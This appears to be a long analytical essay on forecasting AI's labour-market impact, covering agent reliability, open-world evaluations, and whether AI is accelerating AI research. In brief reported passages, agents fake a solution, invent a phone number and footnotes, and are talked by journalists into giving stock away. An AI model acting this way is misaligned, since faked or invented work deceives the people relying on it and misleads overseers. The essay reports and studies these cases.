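### Accuracy has improved faster than reliability

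An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks every time or fails unpredictably on any task. For example, one agent might always succeed on 70% of tasks and always fail on the rest, while another succeeds 80% of the time on every task. The second has the better average, but if it ran each task five times, it would succeed on all five runs for only about a third of the tasks. Many firms would prefer the first agent because they would know which tasks to give it.

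Some developers now report results from repeated runs. According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts at AA-AnalystAgent, an Artificial Analysis test that uses real spreadsheets and reports. Astra's average accuracy across the five attempts could be as low as 62.5%, if it always got the other questions wrong, or as high as 92.5%, if it got each of them right four times out of five.

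Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues measured reliability more fully in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). They tested 14 models on two agent benchmarks and looked at four things:

- whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task
- whether it copes with small changes, such as a reworded instruction
- whether it can tell when it is likely to fail
- how much damage its failures do

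Reliability had improved more slowly than accuracy. Newer models solved many more of the tasks, but they were only a little more dependable.

This supports the normal-technology view's claim that a gap between capability and reliability slows products down. Kapoor co-wrote the essay that made the claim, so a replication by people with no stake in the debate would be valuable. The study came out in February, before the three best models in the RLI table. It describes changes in reliability up to then, and a method for catching errors could still close the gap quickly.

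### How much warning workers would get

How sharply success falls with task length also affects how much notice people get before AI can do their work. On METR's curve for Claude Mythos Preview, the time horizon must grow about 28-fold for the success rate on a task of a given length to rise from 20% to 80%. That takes nearly five doublings, or about 19 months at one doubling every four months. A worker whose tasks all took about the same time could see AI go from mostly failing at them to mostly succeeding in less than two years.

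Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) call this pattern a crashing wave, as opposed to a rising tide, in which AI slowly improves at almost everything at once. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), they tested language models on over 3,000 text-based tasks drawn from the US Department of Labor's descriptions of occupations, and collected more than 17,000 evaluations from people who do those jobs. They found mostly a rising tide. On tasks that take people three to four hours, the models' success rate rose from about 50% in the second quarter of 2024 to about 65% in the third quarter of 2025.

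At that pace (assuming the odds of success keep growing by the same factor), going from 20% to 80% would take about five and a half years, compared with 19 months for the wave. Success would pass 90% in late 2028, in line with the MIT researchers' own projection of 80% to 95% for most text-based tasks by 2029. It would reach 99% in about 2033. Workers would have years to watch AI get better at their jobs, and a ministry would have time to test a retraining scheme before many people needed it.

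This is less reassuring because the MIT researchers counted work of minimally sufficient quality, and because employers do not respond in proportion to AI's success rate. A firm may change nothing while AI improves from 60% to 90%, then stop hiring once checking AI's work costs less than paying a junior employee. Employment would then fall suddenly even though capability rose smoothly. Gradual improvement also affects many occupations at the same time, so a worker who leaves one has fewer safe occupations to move to.

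The RLI results fit neither pattern neatly. As in a rising tide, success depends little on task length, but the best score rose more than sixfold in nine months. Some of that rise came from the better set-up, and multimedia work started from a much lower level than text. Workers in design and video may get less warning than the MIT results suggest report writers will get.

### A threshold that includes reliability and cost

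The earlier list of signposts included an automation rate of 80% on the RLI by the end of 2028. Between October 2025 and July 2026, the odds of success grew by a factor of about 7. If they kept growing at that rate, the best system would reach 80% in about September 2027. At half that rate, it would reach 80% in November 2028, still before the deadline. The original entry should stay in the record as written, but adding a stricter one would better separate the two views.

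Cost belongs in the stricter version because an AI that succeeds often can still be a bad bargain. Suppose a client tries the AI first and hires a professional whenever it fails. The expected cost is

c + (1 − p) × P

where c is the cost of running the AI and checking its work, p is its success rate and P is the professional's price. The client saves money only if c is less than p × P. For Fable 5 on an average $633 project, that is $100, which is below the $150 that the Center for AI Safety allowed it to spend. (The $150 was a limit, and many runs may have cost less.) At an 80% success rate the break-even cost would be $506.

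Any cost threshold should be a share of the professional's price on the same project, because AI prices are changing quickly and a fixed dollar amount would soon be out of date. According to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Fable 5.2 is considerably cheaper than the previous version. OpenAI claims that GPT-6.2 Astra scored higher than Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam at about 5% of Fable's estimated cost per task, though OpenAI ran Fable at its most expensive setting.

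The stricter signpost, proposed here, requires one system to meet all these conditions by the end of 2028, on RLI projects or new ones collected in the same way:

- Human judges accept its work on at least 80% of projects at the first attempt.
- They accept at least 95% of the projects that it hands in as finished.
- On 60 projects chosen at random, which it repeats five times, they accept every version of at least 70%.
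- A run and the client's checking together cost less than 30% of the professional's price.

The 95% condition allows the system to decline about one project in six, but it has to identify the ones it would fail. An agent that submits everything and fails on a fifth of it would leave the client to find the bad work. Repeating the projects rules out an agent that passes by luck, since one with an 80% chance of success on every project would pass all five runs of a given project only 33% of the time. With an 80% success rate, the cost limit means that clients would pay at most half of what they pay today, including the cost of hiring professionals to redo the failures.

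An average success rate combines two outcomes that should move a forecaster in opposite directions. The probabilities below are invented, and confidence in the transformative view again starts at 20%:

| Result at the end of 2028 | Chance under the transformative view | Chance under the normal-technology view | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% average, other conditions met | 55% | 15% | 48% |
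| 80% average, other conditions not met | 20% | 30% | 14% |
| Average below 80% | 25% | 55% | 10% |

Someone who learned only that the average had passed 80% would raise their confidence to 29%. If they then learned that the system was too unreliable or too expensive to use without close supervision, they would lower it to 14%, below where they started. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to become capable long before it becomes dependable, so a high average with poor reliability would support their forecast.

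## Judging a claim that AI finished a multi-day job on its own

The best-known claims about long autonomous work concern one job at a time: an AI agent wrote a compiler, published an app or ran a shop. One job can't yield a success rate like the Remote Labor Index's, but it can be much longer and messier than a benchmark project. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, call such tests open-world evaluations and describe them by five criteria:

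- The agent deals with real users, services or platforms, not a sealed test environment.
- The task would take a person days or weeks, and its steps depend on one another.
- There are only one or a few tasks, so researchers can examine each closely.
- People may step in when the agent hits an obstacle unrelated to the ability under test.
- Researchers judge the run mainly by reading the record of what the agent did.

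A test doesn't have to meet all five criteria. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had Claude agents write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. The agents worked in a sealed environment, but Kapoor and colleagues still include the project because it was a single long task that people assessed by inspection.

### Why one expensive run can come before a benchmark

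Carlini's compiler cost about $20,000. A benchmark with 100 tasks of that size would cost $2 million per model, so benchmark designers choose shorter tasks and smaller budgets. Their benchmarks therefore don't measure whether an agent could finish a longer job with more money.

Benchmarks also count failures that have little to do with ability. If a website shows the agent a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out, the agent may score zero on a task it could otherwise have done. In an open-world evaluation, a person solves the puzzle and the agent carries on.

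The result is closer to the best an agent can do than to what it usually does. Kapoor and colleagues want to know that upper limit because a capability that needs favourable conditions today may soon be widespread. A firm deciding whether to use the agent this month would learn more from its average performance.

### The main cases

The table's figures for the compiler, browser, web framework and shop come from a survey by Kapoor and colleagues, who caution that the only reports on such projects often come from the people who ran them.

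| Job | Time | Reported cost | Human help | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a simple iPhone app (CRUX) | 45 minutes of work, 10 days of waiting | About $1,000 | Five interventions, one avoidable | Apple approved the app |
| Write a C compiler (Carlini) | Two weeks | About $20,000 | Monitoring | It compiles the Linux kernel, but the resulting code is inefficient |
| Write a web browser (Cursor) | One week | $10,000 to $50,000 | Setup only | It displays simple sites but is far from a finished product |
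| Rebuild the web framework Next.js (Cloudflare) | About a week | About $1,100 | An engineer worked with the agent | It covers 94% of the original's programming interface |
| Run a small shop (Anthropic and Andon Labs) | Weeks | Not disclosed | Monitoring | Losses at first, weekly profits later |
| Do three tasks from one researcher's job (Epoch AI) | Hours | $20 to $200 a month | 30 to 60 minutes per task, including comments on a draft | He could use none of the results |
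| Answer two AI research questions (CRUX) | Six days each | Up to $3,000 each, plus computing for experiments | Three kinds of intervention | The original researchers rejected both papers |

CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations) is Kapoor and colleagues' own project. In its first experiment, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 built a breathing-exercise app, published a privacy policy, filled in Apple's forms and submitted the app for review. The agent made two notable errors. It lost track of login details it already had, so a team member had to intervene, and it gave Apple an invented phone number instead of asking for a real one. People intervened four other times, to deal with a software crash and to complete steps that Apple or the team reserved for people.

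The agent spent 45 minutes of the ten days doing the work, which cost about $25. It then checked every few minutes whether Apple had replied, which cost about $975. A comparison with METR's time horizons would need to use the hours a developer takes to do the same steps, not the ten days that passed.

Carlini's compiler passed 99% of a demanding set of tests written for GCC, a widely used free compiler. But once it had grown to about 100,000 lines, fixing one bug tended to break something else. Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, had hundreds of GPT-5.2 agents write over a million lines of code for its browser. Only two or three of the agents worked effectively until the project organized them into a hierarchy.

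Both projects divided programmers. Enthusiasts saw months of expert work done in days, while critics found that the compiler, used as supplied, failed on "hello world", the first program a beginner writes. Kapoor and colleagues, in the essay version of their paper *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, attribute much of the disagreement to the projects' unstated aim. The projects were good evidence that agents can work productively for a long time on a well-defined task, but much weaker evidence that they can produce software people would want to use.

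Running a shop is a job with no clear end. In Project Vend, which began in June 2025, a Claude agent managed stock, prices and customers in Anthropic's office, and lost money through poor planning and excessive discounts. Anthropic reported that the shop made a profit each week with newer models, but Wall Street Journal journalists still talked the agent into giving its stock away. Andon Labs has since given a Claude agent a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco. This should be a better test, because the earlier profits came from an office shop run by the company that makes the model.

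For Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), the researcher Anson Ho gave agents three tasks from his own work. The first was to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model with over forty parameters, which he guessed would take a person several days. Claude Code produced a working site, but many of its predictions differed vastly from the real model's. The second was to write an article. Ho gave Claude about forty comments on its work and would still have preferred to start again. The third was to copy a finished article into two publishing systems, which takes him about two hours. ChatGPT Atlas copied the main text into one of them but made up the footnotes.

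Ho also forecast that AI had a 5% to 10% chance of succeeding at each task on the first try by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by some point between late 2027 and early 2029, depending on the task. The article was easier for him than the website, but he expected AI to succeed at it later, partly because companies find it hard to measure good writing and train for it. He doubted that he would lose his job if AI succeeded at all three tasks, because they are only part of his work and he had not picked the parts hardest to automate.

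### Two questions from unpublished papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, report CRUX's two studies of AI research. In what they call a shadow evaluation, they gave an agent the central question of a paper that was not yet public, then asked the paper's own researchers to grade the result as a conference submission. The agent cannot look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the question.

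Both papers had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about whether researchers can split a language model's "personas", its stable patterns of behaviour, into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights. The other was about how to build an alarm that warns when a model that makes predictions from tables of data becomes less accurate on new data, but stays silent when the data merely looks different. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of credit for its own running costs, rented chips and full web access.

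The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

The research was poor. On a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), the personas paper got a 2 and the alarm paper a 1. Both agents began with sensible ideas, close to those the human researchers had tried first, but dropped them after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The alarm agent gave up on six approaches within 14 hours, then spent the remaining days arguing that no such alarm could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

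Criticism didn't help the agents much. An AI reviewer read their successive drafts and never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither abandoned its approach and started again, though each had more than half of its $3,000 budget left at the end.

The graders were not neutral, because they co-authored the study, knew that AI had written the papers, and had already answered the questions in their own way. Some of the core team are also known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, as they acknowledge. But both papers would have been rejected without review anyway, because they exceeded the conference's page limit. The team repeated the alarm study with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's software, and that agent again ran experiments too small to be conclusive and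 contributed nothing new.

The original researchers spent months on the work, so a fairer comparison would include people who had only six days. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time would have changed the verdict, because the graders objected to the choice of data and experiments rather than how few there were. That is plausible, but a human control group would show whether people could do the work in six days.

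The results describe models from mid-2026, and stronger models have come out since. The team could not test Fable 5 because Anthropic had limited its abilities in advanced AI research. The team plans to repeat the exercise on more papers with newer models, which would make the two rejections a useful baseline.

### Six questions to ask

Kapoor and colleagues advise people who run such tests to define what they are measuring, record every intervention, publish the logs, monitor the agent live, rehearse first and report the cost. Someone who only reads about the result can ask the following questions:

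1. **Who wrote the specification?** Much of a professional's work lies in finding out what the client needs. An agent that copies an existing product skips that part.
2. **Was there an automatic test to aim at?** The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent adjust the training of a small language model, with a score after every attempt. It cut training time by 11% in two days, for under $100. The CRUX research agents had no such score.
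3. **How often did people step in?** Dimitris Papailiopoulos and colleagues asked two coding agents to train a neural network to work as a general-purpose computer. Left alone, both agents faked a solution. With human guidance, one of them succeeded.
4. **How many attempts went unreported?** Generating a research paper with AI is cheap, so a developer can submit dozens and announce the one that a conference accepts.
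5. **Who accepted the result?** Apple approved an app with a sound switch that did nothing. A client who pays for the work and has to use it will usually look harder.
6. **What did it cost in total?** The bill for the AI leaves out the people. CRUX's team spent about eight hours setting up the app experiment, and Ho had to write forty comments on an article he then couldn't use.

### A rebuilt framework and a research paper

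Cloudflare's version of Next.js and CRUX's alarm study took about the same time and had similar AI bills, so they are a good pair to compare using the checklist.

| Question | Next.js rebuild | Alarm study (Claude Opus 4.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The existing framework | The paper's researchers set the question but suggested no method |
| Automatic test | Yes, existing test suites | No; AI reviewers commented on drafts |
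| Interventions | An engineer worked with the agent; Kapoor and colleagues give no count | A fix for a software fault that reset the session 14 times, a 24-hour extension and a request for clearer writing |
| Other attempts | Kapoor and colleagues give no number | Reported: an earlier pilot with less reasoning and a later run with another model |
| Acceptance | Cloudflare released it; outside developers then found security limitations | A researcher behind the original paper gave it 1 out of 6 |
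| Total cost | About $1,100, plus the engineer's time | About $1,200 of the $3,000 credit, plus chips and the team's time |

The difference lies mainly in the first two rows. People had already decided what Next.js should do and written tests to check it, and the existing software Vite supplied much of what the new version needed. The rebuild is good evidence that a company can now copy well-specified software cheaply, which should worry firms that sell such software. But it provides little evidence about work that begins with a vague request.

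The same reasoning applies to porting any program to another language, such as the port of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, to Rust. The old program already defines what the new one should do, and developers can run both and compare the results. Even a perfect port would therefore be weak evidence that AI can decide what to build.

In the alarm study, the agent failed to work out what would count as an answer. The study supports the narrow conclusion that, in mid-2026, a leading agent could run the experiments in a research project but could not choose them well. AI might still speed up research, since a person could choose the experiments and leave the rest to the agent.

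Neither case should change a forecast much. AI would probably do well on software with good tests under both views, so the rebuild has a likelihood ratio near 1. For the research studies, suppose the chance of at least one acceptance was 40% under the transformative view and 15% under the normal-technology view (invented numbers). Two rejections then have a likelihood ratio of 0.71, so a forecaster who started with 20% confidence in the transformative view would drop to 15%. At least one acceptance would have raised it to 40%.

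### What a single success is worth

Critics object that one success shows what is possible but not how often it happens. Kapoor and colleagues concede that a one-off success may be weak evidence of how a typical attempt would go, and they recommend reporting success rates for a given budget where that is affordable.

They reply that an early warning doesn't need a success rate. Institutions adapt slowly, so they benefit from hearing about a capability while it is still expensive and unreliable. The app experiment is a good example because a spammer can tolerate failure. If only one attempt in ten succeeded, building and submitting the apps would still cost about $250 per published app. The team told Apple about the experiment four weeks before publishing it.

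This is a good reply for misuse, where one success in ten can do harm, but a weaker one for forecasts about jobs. An employer who has to check ten pieces of work to find a good one will probably keep the employee. The reply also depends on rare successes soon becoming common. Researchers could test that by repeating each experiment every six months and recording how long a first success takes to become routine.

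Unreported attempts weaken the evidence further. Suppose that an agent completes a certain kind of job half the time if the transformative view is right and a tenth of the time if the normal-technology view is right. If the developer announces one attempt in advance and it succeeds, the likelihood ratio is 5, and confidence in the transformative view rises from 20% to 56%. If the developer quietly makes ten attempts and reports a success, the chance of having one to report is

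1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

where p is the success rate. That is 99.9% under the transformative view and 65% under the normal-technology view. The ratio drops to 1.5, and confidence rises only to 28%. The video of the successful run could be identical in both cases.

### From demonstrations to a signpost

A stronger signpost would be repeated success at multi-day work in several occupations, with no automatic test to aim at, clients who pay for the results, and a full account of human help. The version proposed here has a deadline of the end of 2028 and these conditions:

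- One system attempts 100 jobs, 20 in each of five occupations, and at most one of the five is software development. Each job would take a professional at least three working days.
- Clients write their briefs as they would for a person, and the agent has no automatic test of whether they will accept the work.
- Clients accept and pay for at least 80 of the 100 jobs, including at least 12 in every occupation.
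- The testers register each job before it starts and publish every intervention. Apart from obstacles such as CAPTCHAs, people step in no more than once per job on average.
- The total cost, including the time people spend on setup, supervision and checking, is lower than the professional's price.

If clients accept 80 of 100 jobs, and the jobs are a fair sample, the 95% range for the underlying success rate is roughly 71% to 87%, which is narrow enough to rule out a lucky streak. Clients should agree beforehand to receive a mix of AI and human work without knowing which is which, so that they don't judge the AI's work more harshly or more kindly.

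These conditions test skills the Remote Labor Index leaves out, such as talking to a client who changes their mind. They are also expensive. At $1,000 to $2,000 per job, the whole set would cost clients $100,000 to $200,000, though they would be buying work they wanted anyway. A freelance marketplace would be a good host because it already has the briefs, payments and complaints, but an outside body should decide which jobs count.

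A partial result would also be informative. If agents passed in software but failed in the other four occupations, their success would probably depend on the tests and clear specifications that programmers usually write. Workers in other fields would then have more time before agents could do their work, although firms might start writing such specifications for them too. If agents passed in every occupation but needed someone to step in five times per job, people would still have work as supervisors, and firms would need fewer of them the more jobs each could supervise.

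## Checking whether AI is speeding up AI research

AI companies are well placed to hand multi-day jobs to agents, and they most want to hand over their own research. The transformative view depends on them succeeding at this. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in Asterisk that recursive self-improvement would make their own view more likely to be wrong, so evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research should change a forecaster's view more than most other evidence.

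### Four measures that people confuse

| Measure | Latest figure for Anthropic | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code written by AI | Over 80% (May 2026) | Whether the code was useful |
| Share of research led by AI | 26% (August 2026) | Whether the work went any faster |
| Uplift per researcher | About 12-fold, by staff's own estimate (October 2026) | Work that AI does not speed up |
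| Speed of overall progress | About 1.9 times the earlier pace (year to October 2026) | What caused the change |

The share of code comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, and the share of research comes from a post the company published in September. The other two figures come from a METR study described below.

A company can do very well on the first three measures while its overall progress barely speeds up. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, of which researchers spend 40 writing code, 40 waiting for experiments and 20 deciding what to try and what the results mean. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, those 40 days shrink to 4 and the project takes 64 days, so research goes only 1.56 times as fast. Even instant coding would leave 60 days of other work. The general formula, known as Amdahl's law, is

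overall speed = 1 / (1 − s + s/k)

where s is the share of the time that AI affects and k is how many times faster that part becomes. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic ran into this problem itself. Once Claude was writing more of the code, human review became the constraint.

The formula also shows how staff could feel 12 times as productive while their company progresses only twice as fast. That would happen if the 12-fold gain applied to about 55% of the work and the rest took as long as before.

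### What the companies say about themselves

Anthropic's index sorts the company's research tasks by how much of the work Claude does. The share that Claude "leads", under human supervision, rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Naam points out that Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of the tasks but completed none autonomously. Anthropic used its own models to rate the tasks.

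The index doesn't measure speed, so AI leading a quarter of the work doesn't tell us how much faster progress became. Anthropic gives separate estimates of speed in its system cards, the technical reports that accompany new models. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* cites a speed-up of at least 1.5 times from the card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times from the card for Claude Haiku 5.5. Anthropic did not claim in either case that the speed of progress had doubled.

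In September 2026 OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But that month Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reported that over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed human intervention.

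Naam notes that OpenAI's models sometimes needed help even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, succeeding without intervention 86% of the time. Their 80% time horizon on this work was roughly 15 minutes over the first seven months of the year, and July was no better than the average. METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview, about three hours, is 12 times as long, but it covers different tasks and a different company's model. People may also have stepped in to save time when the model would eventually have managed alone. Still, models that need this much supervision are a long way from replacing the researchers.

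The companies choose the tasks, the definitions and usually the graders, so outsiders have to take much of the evidence on trust. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. One problem was a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

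### Why surveys are not enough

An experiment by METR gives good reason to distrust people's estimates of their own speed. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers to work on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well. The researchers randomly chose which tasks the developers could use AI for. The developers took 19% longer on those tasks. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

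The random draw makes this good evidence about those developers and early-2025 tools, but it provides little evidence about unfamiliar code, where AI may help more, or about today's agents.

METR then ran a larger trial with newer tools, again choosing at random which tasks allowed AI, and linked to the data in its *February 2026 progress report*. Developers who returned from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took about 4% less, but both uncertainty ranges included no effect. In *Beyond benchmarks*, Mogensen and Stockton say the result points towards a speed-up but caution that problems with the method limit confidence in it.

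The main problem is that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. The trial therefore probably missed the people and tasks that AI helps most. Timing tasks also became harder, because a developer can leave an agent working on one and start another. The true speed-up was probably larger than the estimates, but the trial cannot show by how much.

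### METR's investigation of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's records on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed its staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thought the true rate could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier one.

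The central evidence was Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on it had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

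The 12-fold uplift comes from informal Slack polls, and METR treated it as very weak evidence. Staff put little effort into their answers, and an individual's uplift is not the same as uplift for the whole company. A few months earlier, staff had reported about half as much uplift with Claude Mythos 5.

The scores of Anthropic's public models give a rough check. On Epoch AI's index, they rose 23.5 points in the 21 months from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4.5, then 24 points in just under a year to Claude Fable 5.2, about 1.8 times as fast. Some of the later gain may have come from catching up, since Opus 4.5 had only matched the score that OpenAI's GPT-5 reached three months earlier. The industry's best score has risen much more steadily.

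METR also cautions that the index could overstate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR's researchers disagreed about some of the evidence, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it access to their models.

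The biggest problem is that readers cannot check most of the argument. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the removals in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued the details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster. He also said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised a report on where Anthropic stands against its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities.

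That policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed it, though she did not present this as METR's official finding. A stricter test would require AI alone to double the pace of progress and keep it doubled. If AI caused 80% of the rise to between 1.9 and 2 times the earlier pace, AI alone raised it to about 1.7 or 1.8 times. That is just short of a doubling, but the uncertainty is too large to tell whether Anthropic has passed the test.

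### Can the loop sustain itself?

The pace of AI progress can double without continuing to accelerate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. The paper calls this self-sustaining acceleration.

In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps researchers find better algorithms. New ideas also become harder to find. The loop sustains itself only if AI adds research effort faster than the ideas get harder:

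r × e × c > 1

Here r is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so r is about 1. The second term, e, is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch index. The third, c, links algorithmic efficiency to the index and is about 6.5, so tripling efficiency adds about 7 points. Those 7 points must make AI useful enough to triple research effort if researchers are to find the next tripling just as quickly. This requires e to be above 1/6.5, which means each point must increase research effort by more than roughly 15%.

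Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain at about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when AI's effect on engineers was not clearly above zero. Anthropic's engineers later reported a fourfold uplift, which is equivalent to compound growth of 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a nearly 12-fold uplift.

Staff have now reported a 12-fold uplift, but with better models. If the model they used scored about as high as Fable 5.2, which is 32 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the gain is only about 8% per point, compounded. A survey of engineers also probably overstates the gain in research effort, because their labour is only one input.

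The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but they also cite a newer estimate by Anson Ho that puts the gain at tenfold a year for the whole development process. With Ho's figure, and research effort still tripling, the threshold falls to about 7% per point and the loop would already sustain itself. But if research effort is more than tripling, the threshold is higher, and OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models grew 100-fold in six months. In a 2026 note for METR, two of these researchers call the calculation "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

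Even a self-sustaining loop could produce only a short burst of progress. If a piece of software already runs at half its maximum efficiency, AI can at most double its speed. Progress could also be narrow, with AI getting much better at tasks that can be scored quickly and automatically, including parts of AI research, but improving less at the rest of the economy's work. CRUX's research agents were uneven in this way, as they ran experiments well but chose them badly.

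### Naam's case against a runaway, and the reply

Naam is more pessimistic about the loop than Cunningham and colleagues. Their figures imply that it would have to be a little under twice as strong to sustain itself, while he puts the shortfall at 5 to 10 times. Different assumptions about how much AI helps researchers could explain much of a gap that size. METR's survey of technical workers found a self-reported uplift of 1.4 to 2 times. With those numbers, the same calculation gives a gain of only 2% to 4% per point, and the loop would have to be roughly 4 to 7 times as strong to sustain itself.

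According to Noahpinion, Naam also argues that each gain in capability should speed up research by less than the one before, and that keeping up the pace will take exponentially more money and computing power. In September, Naam saw no sign that progress was accelerating. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that AI progress has sped up, but they agree with Naam about the rising cost, as each further unit of progress has required more research spending.

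People who expect acceleration reply that Naam looked at public models. Mowshowitz argues that the change at Anthropic is clear only when the chart includes unreleased models, and that METR saw no strong bottleneck ahead. He thinks a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel adds that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI suddenly became good at, because persistence and speed can find many easy improvements that people have missed.

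METR's findings weaken Naam's claim that there is no acceleration, at least for Anthropic. They do not weaken his point about autonomy, since Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mainly assists people and contributes little on its own. METR also has little confidence in its conclusion about bottlenecks, which changed several times during the investigation, and Anthropic removed the analysis behind it. Extrapolating in either direction from one year at one company is therefore risky.

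Mowshowitz also says that progress is several months ahead of *AI 2027*. That may be too strong, because the scenario's progress multiplier leaves out computing power. If algorithms supply half of progress, overall progress can be 1.75 times as fast only if algorithmic progress is 2.5 times as fast. The scenario's multiplier is due to reach 3 in January 2027, so Anthropic would be roughly on schedule in October.

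### What the companies could publish

Cotra wants companies to report their highest internal benchmark scores on a fixed schedule, such as every three months. They usually publish scores when they release a model, so a company's internal models could be far ahead while its products improved slowly. Both sides of the debate think a secret acceleration would be dangerous, and regular reporting would make it harder to hide.

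Cotra would also replace the share of code written by AI with the share of pull requests that AI both mostly wrote and mostly reviewed. This is a better measure because it counts only work that no longer waits for a person. It should be published with figures on defects, since a company could raise the share by letting AI approve poor code. She also wants to know how many higher-level decisions companies leave to AI, and would like them to run randomised trials when they introduce new internal tools.

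Companies may not want to share such data. They could report to an independent body that publishes only an industry average, but Cotra thinks there are so few leading companies that people would guess whose figures were whose. She also doubts that a small government agency receiving the data in confidence could interpret it quickly or raise the alarm credibly.

Cunningham and colleagues' own list of indicators includes research spending by type, growth in algorithmic efficiency and the share of technical advances that AI produced. They also suggest a cheap survey of research managers on how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If more researchers would help little without more computing power, automated researchers would probably run into the same limit.

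The next measurement of speed should change a forecast more than the last one. Suppose METR's result had a 60% chance under the transformative view and 30% under the normal-technology view (invented numbers, as before). That result would raise confidence in the transformative view from 20% to 33%. A stronger signpost, proposed here, would be for outside evaluators to find that AI alone has raised a leading company's pace to at least four times its level before October 2025, for a full year ending by December 2028. If this has a 40% chance under the transformative view and 5% under the normal-technology view, meeting it would raise confidence from 33% to 80%. Missing it would lower confidence from 33% to 24%, provided evaluators had enough access to check.

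## Reading employment data by age

Most people would feel the effects of faster research inside AI companies through their jobs. So far, the clearest change in American payroll data is among early-career workers, aged 22 to 25. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) compared this group's employment in occupations highly exposed to AI with its employment in other occupations. By June 2026, the group's employment in the highly exposed occupations was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with the others.

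A shortage of first jobs fits both views, so the 19% gap would do little to show which is right, even if AI caused all of it. Better evidence would come from which ages the decline reaches next and whether employers start dismissing workers as well as hiring fewer.

### Why beginners might be affected first

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge, the kind found in textbooks, more easily than tacit knowledge, which comes with practice. A trainee accountant who has just passed her exams can explain the rules for recording a lease, and so can a chatbot. Her manager has also learned which clients tend to hide bad news. Employers often give beginners routine, checkable tasks and let them learn the rest on the job. AI that does those tasks removes a reason to hire beginners, and it may make senior staff more productive.

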